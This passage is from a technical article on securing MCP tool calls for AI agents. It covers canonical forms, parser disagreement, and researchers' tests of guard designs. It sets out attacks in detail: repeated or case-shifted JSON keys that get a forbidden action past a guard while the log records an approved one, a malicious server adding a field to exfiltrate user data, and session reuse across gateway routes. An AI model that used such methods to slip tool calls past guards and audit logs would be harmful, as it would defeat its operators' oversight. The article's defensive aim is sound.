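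CWE-179 also covers clean-up steps. In MITRE's example, a script refuses folder names that contain `..`, then deletes every tilde because other scripts give the tilde a special meaning. The name `.~.` passes the check and becomes `..`. The toy guard would fail in the same way on `pri~vate` if a later program removed tildes. MITRE observes that these errors usually come from badly implemented defences, and expects them to become more common as secure programming spreads.

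CWE-179 and CWE-180 both describe a single product that does its steps in the wrong order. When two products are involved, the databases often use other labels. GitLab labels the Envoy gateway flaw as improper handling of letter case. Docker's *CVE-2026-27896* gives the Go SDK flaw that label and a second one, "Interpretation Conflict". GitLab lists the FastMCP flaw as server-side request forgery, which is what the flaw allows an attacker to do. Someone who searches only for CWE-179 and CWE-180 will miss all three.

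MITRE recommends decoding and canonicalising an input to the application's "current internal representation" before validating it, and never decoding the same input twice. This is good advice for a program that checks its own input. But a developer writing a guard to sit in front of someone else's server may not know the server's internal representation, and so needs a more explicit statement of what the guard's canonical form must do.

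### Five conditions for a canonical form

Let `x` and `y` be two inputs, and let `c(x)` be the canonical form that the guard computes from `x`. Let `run(x)` be what the executor does given `x`, such as opening a particular file. Let `d` be any decoding or other conversion that happens after the check.

| | Condition in words | In symbols | A case that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inputs that the executor treats alike have one form | If `run(x) = run(y)`, then `c(x) = c(y)` | node-tar kept ß and ss apart, but the file system didn't |
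| 2 | Applying `c` again changes nothing | `c(c(x)) = c(x)` | Spotify's second pass produced another user's name |
| 3 | Later steps change nothing | `d(c(x)) = c(x)` for every `d` | Microsoft's IIS decoded a path again after checking it |
| 4 | Inputs that legitimately differ keep different forms | If `run(x) ≠ run(y)`, then `c(x) ≠ c(y)` | Git's new check briefly mistook Ň for G |
| 5 | The executor receives the form that the guard checked | The executor runs `c(x)`, not `x` | n8n checked an array and then passed it on unchanged |

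Condition 5 requires the guard to replace the caller's input `x` with its canonical form `c(x)`, which is safe only if both lead to the same action. Conditions 2 and 4 guarantee this. By condition 2, `x` and `c(x)` have the same canonical form, and by condition 4, inputs with the same canonical form lead to the same action. So `run(c(x))` equals `run(x)`.

A developer can meet condition 1 by widening the check or narrowing the executor. Git's developers widened the check to cover everything that the file system treats as `.git`. The Go SDK's maintainers narrowed the executor so that it no longer treated `Method` as `method`. Narrowing the executor is usually better where possible, because it helps every guard in front of it.

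Condition 5 requires the form that the guard itself computed. The Envoy gateway's rewritten message didn't qualify, because it came from the gateway's reading of a call that an earlier proxy had read differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also found that parsing a call once in the guard doesn't help if the guard then forwards the original bytes.

agentgateway's old size limit broke two conditions. One can think of shortening a body as a canonicalising function, and it meets condition 2, because a shortened body doesn't get any shorter the second time. But it gives the same form to all long bodies that begin alike, which breaks condition 4, and the gateway forwarded the full body, which breaks condition 5. Had it forwarded the shortened body, the policy's answer would have been right for the request that arrived, although the request would probably have failed.

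All of this depends on `run`, so no canonical form is correct in general. A form that works on a Linux server can be wrong for the same tool on a Mac, and an upgrade can invalidate it, as a Python upgrade did at Spotify.

The function `c` may also reject an input, which makes the conditions much easier to meet. Any path that the repaired schema's pattern accepts can serve as its own canonical form, so conditions 2 and 4 hold automatically, and the usual decoders do not change it. Only condition 1 must be checked on the machine, because a symbolic link could still make two permitted names lead to the same file.

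### A file really named `a%20b`

Suppose the reports folder contains one file named `a b` and another literally named `a%20b`, perhaps because a browser saved it that way. The developer of a guard doesn't know how many times later programs will decode the argument, so they make the guard decode it repeatedly until it stops changing.

| Argument | Decoded zero times | Decoded once | Decoded until nothing changes |
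|---|---|---|---|
| `a b` | `a b` | `a b` | `a b` |
| `a%20b` | `a%20b` | `a b` | `a b` |
| `a%2520b` | `a%2520b` | `a%20b` | `a b` |

The last column meets conditions 2 and 3, since `a b` contains nothing left to decode, but it breaks condition 4 because both files now have the same form. If the guard forwards that form, every request for `a%20b` returns the report named `a b` instead, and a tool that deletes files would delete the wrong one.

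Leaving the argument unchanged keeps the two files distinct, but if a later program decodes the name, `a%20b` becomes `a b` after the check and condition 3 fails. As long as that later step remains, no choice of `c` can handle the file named `a%20b` correctly, because the executor has to receive a name that decoding leaves unchanged, and decoding changes the only name this file has.

There are three ways out:

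- The guard can refuse any argument that decoding would change. This is safe, and it makes `a%20b` unavailable.
- Whoever maintains the executor can remove the extra decoding.
- The guard, or the program that forwards the call, can encode the name once for each later decoding. It sends `a%2520b`, and the executor's decoding restores `a%20b`.

Encoding relaxes condition 3 slightly. If `e` is the encoding, the requirement becomes `d(e(c(x))) = c(x)`, so the value may change on the way as long as it arrives intact. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) uses nearly the same formula for communication in general. It warns that when decoding an encoded message doesn't return the original, the receiver may do something the sender didn't expect, and an attacker who can produce such messages can exploit this. Encoding requires the sender to know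 how many times the value will be decoded. The guard usually doesn't know this for an arbitrary MCP server, and when it doesn't, refusal is the only one of the three it can rely on.

A guard can still over-decode an argument to check for attacks, as long as it doesn't pass the decoded result on to the tool. The danger of a comparison error depends on whether the guard uses an allowlist or a denylist.

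| Mistake in the comparison | With a denylist | With an allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| One file has two forms (condition 1 fails) | May let a forbidden file through | Refuses a permitted file |
| Two files share a form (condition 4 fails) | Refuses a harmless file | May let an unlisted file through |

Decoding too much causes the second mistake. For example, `a b` may be on an allowlist when a call requests `a%20b`. If the guard decodes the name for the check but forwards the original text, the call passes and opens a file that nobody approved. If the guard forwards `a b`, the call opens a permitted file, but not the one requested. Condition 5 therefore replaces a security fault with a wrong result, which is better when the tool reads files but may not be when it deletes them.

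### Can anyone prove that two parsers agree?

Safe validation depends on parsers agreeing, so it would be useful to prove that they do. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of computer security, studies when such a proof is possible. It treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, argues that programs that exchange messages can be secure together only if their parsers are equivalent. Whether anyone can check this equivalence depends on how expressive the grammar is.

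| Grammar | What a parser for it needs | Can a program always decide whether two such grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount of memory | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Also a stack, to keep track of nesting | Yes |
| Nondeterministic context-free, and anything stronger | The ability to pursue several readings, or more | No |

The "no" in the last row is a mathematical result about all possible pairs of grammars, so faster computers won't change it. If two parsers always finish but disagree on some input, a tester who tries every input in turn will eventually find a disagreement. If they never disagree, the search never ends, and the tester can't tell that it never will. Tests can therefore prove that two parsers differ, but passing any number of them doesn't prove that the parsers agree.

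Sassaman and colleagues had seen this in practice in the certificates that identify websites. The certificate format requires a parser more powerful than any in the table's first two rows, and programmers wrote the parsers by hand. When a certificate contained several names, the OpenSSL library returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted two of the later ones, and Firefox accepted any name because the last entry was a wildcard. When a name contained a null character, some programs matched the certificate to a different site than others did. Repeated entries and null characters later caused the same problems in JSON parsers.

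JSON fits this theory fairly well. Sassaman and colleagues call it "arguably the closest to our recommendation" for exchanging nested data between programs. Bratus (2020), one of LangSec's founders, describes context-free languages as a "sweet spot" where automated reasoning still works, and JSON's basic grammar is deterministic context-free. A program could therefore decide from the grammars of two strict JSON parsers whether they accept the same documents, so the undecidability result is no reason to think that JSON can't be made safe.

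Two parsers may accept the same object and return different values for `path` if the object repeats that key. The theorem compares only sets of strings, but a guard also needs the resulting values to match. Even the parse trees can be identical, since each tree contains both copies of `path` and the parser drops one only when it builds the object.

A rule against repeated names would remove this difference, but it would also take JSON out of the convenient class, because a parser would have to compare names of any length. This complicates proofs more than programming, since a program only needs to keep a list of the names already seen. A closed schema permits only a fixed set of names, which puts JSON back in the convenient class because the parser only has to remember which of them have appeared at each level.

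The decidable cases also concern grammars, but real parsers are programs written in general-purpose languages. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of such programs, however simple the format they read. Even a single parser can give different results for the same input. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave vLLM, a server for running language models, a tool call in its Python-style format with two values for `path`. One was `report.pdf` and the other ended in `.env`. The parser kept the second value when it read the complete response, but produced a third, `report.pdf.env`, when it streamed the same response in pieces.

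A canonical form makes the problem smaller. If the executor receives only canonical documents, the two parsers have to agree on those and may disagree about everything else. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz suggest the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which fixes the order of keys, the spacing, and the spelling of strings and numbers. It would turn this document:

```json
{ "path": "s\u0061les/spring.txt", "count": 12.0 }
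```

into this one:

```json
{"count":12,"path":"sales/spring.txt"}
```

The guard still has to reject repeated keys while it parses, and to refuse numbers that some programs can't represent exactly. This contradicts Postel's Law, an old internet maxim that programs should be liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues object that the maxim sacrifices consistent parsing for compatibility. The Python SDK makes the same tradeoff on a small scale when it turns strings into lists.

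JCS canonicalizes only the JSON layer and leaves the content of strings, such as `sales%2Fspring.txt` or a database query, unchanged. According to Sassaman and colleagues, the database language SQL was context-free until it gained a clause for recursive queries, which made it as powerful as a general-purpose programming language. They consider validating arbitrary SQL hopeless, and recommend defining a small safe subset for each application and generating a parser for it. For example, a reports tool could accept one column name, one comparison and one value, and build the query itself.

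## Defences and how they fared in tests

A canonical form protects a tool call only if the executor runs that form. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested how much this matters by comparing five designs, assuming an attacker who knows how each one works.

| Design | What happens before the call runs | What the executor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict schema validation | The guard checks the arguments against the schema | The original text |
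| Strict generation mode | The provider forces the model's output to fit the schema | The original text |
| Parse twice and compare | The guard uses two parsers and refuses the call if they disagree | The original text |
| Check once, forward the original | The guard parses the text once and checks the result | The original text |
| Parse once, run the result | The guard parses the text once and checks the result | The call that the guard checked |

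### What got past each design

The researchers made nine attempts on each design except strict generation, which acts before an attacker on the route can alter the call. Eight attempts used a key that was repeated or ended in a null character. In the ninth, they wrote one letter of a blocked word as a JSON escape, against a guard that searched the raw text. The table shows how many attempts got the attacker's call to run.

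| Design | Repeated key, two official MCP SDKs (6) | Key with a null character, old `segmentio` (2) | Escaped word (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict schema validation | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Parse twice: Python keeping the first copy, and the last | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Parse twice: Python keeping the last copy, and old `segmentio` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Check once, forward the original | 6 | 2 | 1 |
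| Parse once, run the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schema validation stopped none of the attacks because every malicious document was valid under the schema. Checking the arguments once failed because the guard and the executor could read the same arguments differently. In the researchers' attack on an airline task from τ-bench, a set of customer-service exercises for agents, the user wanted to cancel a reservation. A compromised gateway put another customer's reservation under `reservation_id` and the user's own under `Reservation_ID`. The guard used Go's decoder, which ignores letter case and keeps the last match, so it found the user's reservation and approved the call. The executor, an official MCP SDK, matched the name exactly and cancelled the other customer's $1,203 booking. The log recorded an approved cancellation of the user's reservation.

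The guard in that attack parsed the call and checked it correctly, but it forwarded the original text, which the executor parsed again by its own rules. Signing that text wouldn't have helped, because the signature stays valid however each program parses the text.

Parsing twice works when the second parser reads the text as the executor does. Two settings of Python's parser both treat a key with a null character as a separate, unknown key, so comparing them misses the attack. Adding the old `segmentio` decoder exposed a disagreement. In the airline attack, Python as the second parser caught the odd capitals, but `segmentio` missed them because it ignores letter case, as the guard did. An operator would need to run the same version of the executor's parser and update it whenever the executor changes. Even that doesn't help a guard that searches raw text, because all JSON parsers decode escapes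 the same way.

For a larger test, the researchers generated 7,412 inputs by combining unusual keys, values and numbers. When the guard kept the first copy of a repeated key and the executor was Python, and no defence was in place, 361 of these inputs ran the attacker's action. Schema validation reduced this to 352, and checking once left it at 361. Parsing once let none through, whether the executor was Python or any of four others. The paper gives no figures on these inputs for parsing twice or strict generation.

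Parsing once stopped all 7,412 inputs, but that figure overstates its benefit because about 95% of them did no harm to that first pair of programs anyway. The comparison with 361 is more informative.

The researchers also replayed 1,120 ordinary calls that six commercial models had written for four tools. The parse-once defence blocked none of them and filled in a missing default value in 200. That is encouraging, but few things can cause this design to block a call, because it drops unknown fields instead of rejecting them and doesn't check types.

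### What strict generation modes are good for

In the tests, the model never left out an optional field when OpenAI's strict mode was on. This removed one source of disagreement, because it no longer mattered whether a later program filled in defaults.

OpenAI's strict mode was less compatible with tool schemas than its default mode. It refused all 80 requests for a tool whose schema used `oneOf`, a keyword that lets a value match one of several alternative schemas, while the default mode accepted the same tool.

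Strict mode has no effect on a gateway that rewrites the call afterwards. It also relies on the schema it gets, so if a malicious server adds a required field to a tool, as in the attack with the `encoding` field, strict mode would presumably make the model fill that field more reliably.

### Parsing once, step by step

Suppose that the approved schema for `read_report` has a `path` and an optional `include_drafts`, which defaults to false. This text arrives:

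```json
{"path": "s\u0061les/spring.txt", "Path": "sales/summer.txt"}
```

1. **Parse.** The guard parses the text once, along with any argument that the operator has marked as containing JSON. It now has a `path` of `sales/spring.txt` and a separate `Path`.
2. **Keep the approved fields.** The guard drops `Path`, which the schema doesn't declare. It does the same inside nested objects.
3. **Fill in defaults.** It adds `include_drafts` with the value false, so that no later program has to.
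4. **Decide.** It applies its policy to the resulting object. A filter that needs text searches the text written from this object, not the text that arrived.
5. **Serialise.** If the executor is a separate program, the guard writes the object in the canonical form of RFC 8785 (JCS): `{"include_drafts":false,"path":"sales/spring.txt"}`.
6. **Seal.** It computes a code from this text and the call's unique ID, using a secret key that it shares with the executor.
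7. **Execute.** The executor checks the seal before it parses anything, and runs the call only under that ID. It seals the result too, so that the model can't receive one call's answer as another's.
8. **Log.** The system records the call that ran.

Within a single process, the guard can pass the object directly to the tool, so steps 5 and 6 are unnecessary. Between processes, the executor still has to parse the canonical text, but that text is unambiguous.

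JCS needs a dedicated library because Python's `json.dumps`, even with sorted keys and no spaces, writes `12.0` where JCS writes `12`. JCS also treats every number as double-precision floating point, so a tool should take long account numbers as strings.

The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to see what each contributes.

| Part removed | Test | What got through |
|---|---|---|
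| Dropping undeclared fields | The 7,412 inputs | 48, all on old `segmentio` |
| Dropping them in nested objects | The same inputs, nested | 48, all on old `segmentio` |
| Parsing JSON text inside strings | The same inputs, inside a string | 100 or 148, depending on the Go decoder |
| Parsing JSON text inside strings | 154 strings that models had copied from a hostile document | All 154 |
| The seal | Seven repeated keys and seven escapes, inserted after the check | All 14, on five of six executors |

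Canonical JSON isn't enough by itself, as the 48 inputs in the first row show. Each contained a key ending in a null character. The guard treated the key as an unknown field and wrote it out in canonical form, but the old `segmentio` then read it as the real field.

With the full design, the forbidden delete from the researchers' test of call IDs never ran.

Parsing once also stopped the malicious server from collecting the user's workstation name through an added `encoding` field. The guard stripped the field from 50 file-reading calls and 140 customer-service calls, and no user data leaked. The server rejected every stripped call because its schema required the field, which produced an error that someone could notice.

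### Where the design stops

The design doesn't follow `oneOf` or `anyOf`, so a tool that declares fields inside them needs separate handling. Only 2% of the surveyed tools used these or two related keywords, but those tools were spread across almost a quarter of the servers. The share may grow, since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol began allowing any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema.

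It parses JSON text only in arguments that the operator has marked, and the operator has to find these by reading the tool descriptions.

The seal prevents changes to a call in transit, but it doesn't stop someone who holds the key. An attacker can also resend an identical sealed call within its time limit, unless the executor keeps a record of the calls it has already run.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz designed the defence, the attacks and most of the guards' policies themselves. They have released their test programs, but not the code for two of the executors tested, which are SDKs they haven't yet named. Outsiders can check only part of the result for now.

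The missing type check matters most here. Parsing the call once ensures that the guard and the executor receive the same arguments, but a guard like n8n's will still check `path` incorrectly if it holds an array. A file system or web service could also convert the value later.

### Types, identifiers and encoding

The guard therefore still has to refuse values of the wrong type, as the repaired schema does.

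Tool arguments should use a short list of allowed values instead of free text where possible. An `enum` of report names leaves nothing to decode, normalise or match by appearance. If the reports change daily, a second tool can list them and return an identifier for each, and `read_report` can accept that identifier instead of a path. The Model Context Protocol specification gives similar advice for tools that keep state between calls. It prefers identifiers with no internal structure, because callers may try to parse or guess structured ones. It also describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability". A server with user accounts should therefore check the caller's permission every time, because knowing a report's identifier shouldn't be enough to read it.

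Some arguments have to remain free text, such as a customer's name or a search term. The code that puts such a value into a URL, query or command should encode it there, or pass it separately:

```python
url = base + "/reports/" + quote(name, safe="")
rows = db.execute("SELECT text FROM reports WHERE name = ?", [name])
subprocess.run(["wc", "-w", "--", name])
```

The first line encodes the value as one URL segment, after an earlier check has rejected `.` and `..`. The second sends the query and the value to the database separately, so a quotation mark in the name can't end the string and start a new command. The third starts a program without a shell, and the two hyphens mark the end of the options.

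A guard can't encode arguments in advance, because each destination has its own rules. If the guard percent-encoded a name that was later used in a database query, the query would search for the wrong name.

### Confining the executor

All the measures so far depend on somebody reading a string correctly. File and network permissions don't. If the operator runs the report server in a container, this command gives it the `sales` folder and nothing else from the reports:

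```
docker run -i --rm --network none --read-only \
  -v /srv/reports/sales:/reports:ro report-server
```

The server exchanges messages through standard input and output, so it needs no network. It has read-only access to the sales reports. The `private` folder doesn't exist inside the container, so no spelling of its name and no symbolic link can reach it.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, recommends giving a server's token access only to what its tools need and separating read access from write access. Its example is GitHub's system for agent workflows, which runs its MCP server read-only and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions.

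Confinement can't prevent misuse of an action that the executor must be able to perform. An airline's server has to cancel reservations, and a container can't check whose reservation is being cancelled, but the server can. The benchmark's tool checked only whether the reservation existed. Comparing it with the logged-in customer's account would have stopped that attack, even with both parsers unchanged. Of all these measures, I expect an ownership check in the backend would take the least work to add to most existing services.

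### The toy guard, rebuilt

The original toy guard searched a path for the word "private" and returned true or false. The new version takes a report's name from a fixed list and returns the arguments it approved:

```python
REPORTS = {"spring": "spring.txt", "summer": "summer.txt"}

def no_repeats(pairs):
    result = dict(pairs)
    if len(result) < len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("repeated key")
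    return result

def approve(arguments_text):
    arguments = json.loads(arguments_text, object_pairs_hook=no_repeats)
    if type(arguments) is not dict or set(arguments) != {"report"}:
        raise ValueError("expected exactly one argument, 'report'")
    name = arguments["report"]
    if type(name) is not str or name not in REPORTS:
        raise ValueError("'report' must be one of: " + ", ".join(REPORTS))
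    return {"report": name}

def read_report(arguments):
    return Path("/reports", REPORTS[arguments["report"]]).read_text()
```

The application runs `read_report(approve(arguments_text))` and treats any error as a refusal. The tool never receives the original text, and the file name comes from the operator's list instead of the model.

| What arrives | Original guard | Rebuilt guard |
|---|---|---|
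| A forbidden name in a one-element array | Allows | Refuses, because it isn't a string |
| The same key twice | Checks only the last copy | Refuses |
| An extra, undeclared field | Ignores it | Refuses |
| A forbidden name in percent-encoding, Base64 or full-width letters | Allows | Refuses, because it isn't on the list |
| A permitted name with one letter written as a JSON escape | Allows | Allows, and passes on the plain name |

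This guard refuses calls that contain undeclared fields, while the researchers' design drops the fields. Both are safe, but refusing the call reports the mistake to the model, and dropping the fields keeps more calls working. If the server runs in the container above, a mistake in `REPORTS` can at worst expose another sales report.

### What the MCP specification requires

The specification of 28 July 2026 says that servers must "validate all tool inputs", but its rules on tools don't define what counts as validation. The related rules are more specific:

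| Rule | Who must follow it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a schema that names no version as JSON Schema 2020-12 | Clients and servers | Must |
| Don't automatically fetch parts of a schema from the network | Clients and servers | Must |
| Reject a schema that fails because an external part is missing, instead of treating it as permissive | Clients and servers | Should |
| Refuse a request whose headers and body differ | Servers that process the body | Must |
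| Show inputs to the user, and log tool use | Clients | Should |

The first three come from the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The rule on versions should prevent many of the cases where validators give different results, since almost none of the surveyed schemas specify a version.

The rules on tools don't cover repeated keys. They recommend using `additionalProperties` to close the schema only for tools without parameters, and the specification's examples with parameters leave it open. A server can therefore follow these rules and still accept most of the malicious documents in the tests. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz want the protocol to require a single valid reading of every argument object and to give schemas a way to mark JSON text.

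The header rule can also cause requests to fail when a careful guard changes them. Suppose a server asks clients to copy the optional argument `include_drafts` into a header. A client that omits the argument correctly omits the header too. If a gateway then fills in the default, the body contains a value with no matching header, and Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject the request. A gateway that rewrites arguments must therefore rewrite their headers too.

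### Other people's servers, refused calls and older clients

Parsing once is easiest when one organisation controls both the guard and the executor. A server run by another company won't check a seal unless its developers add that feature. The guard can still close the approved schema, forward canonical text and connect directly to the server over an encrypted connection, so no other program handles the call in between. The guard can't control what the server does with the arguments afterwards, which is a reason to permit only plain names and give the server as little access as possible. Many third-party MCP servers run on the user's own machine, where the operator can confine them regardless of who wrote them.

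Refused calls cause delays, and a few legitimate tasks will fail. Error messages that help the model correct its call reduce this problem a little. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers should, since November 2025, report invalid inputs as tool errors, which the model can see and correct. The rebuilt guard's error message lists the permitted names to help the model do this. Retrying doesn't help if a client always sends lists as strings, and the 1,120 ordinary calls don't show how common such clients are. An operator can find out by running the new rules for a week in a mode that only logs the calls they would have refused. For tools that delete data or send money, it makes sense to enforce the rules from the start.

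The Model Context Protocol proposal lets servers accept older clients that don't send the new headers, but a gateway that relies on those headers should reject such clients. A guard that parses the request body itself can serve both older and newer clients. This approach loses the speed and simplicity that the headers were meant to provide, but the guard has to parse the body anyway to check arguments that no header contains.

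Older versions of the protocol also have sessions, which let a client reuse a connection. With sessions, a gateway can check a call against one route's policy but send it to another route's server, even when every program reads the arguments the same way. Guan opened a session in agentgateway on a route that denied all tool calls, then used the session's ID on a route that allowed them all. The gateway applied the second route's policy but sent the call to the first route's server. Version 1.4.0 fixes this by checking that the session belongs to the server that the current request selects. The July revision removes protocol sessions, but a gateway that still supports older clients needs the check.

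The number of older clients should fall. All four main SDKs from the Model Context Protocol project supported the new revision on the day of its release, and the project is phasing out its oldest HTTP transport over a year. In the meantime, an operator can let older clients use tools that only read harmless data and require the new version for all other tools.
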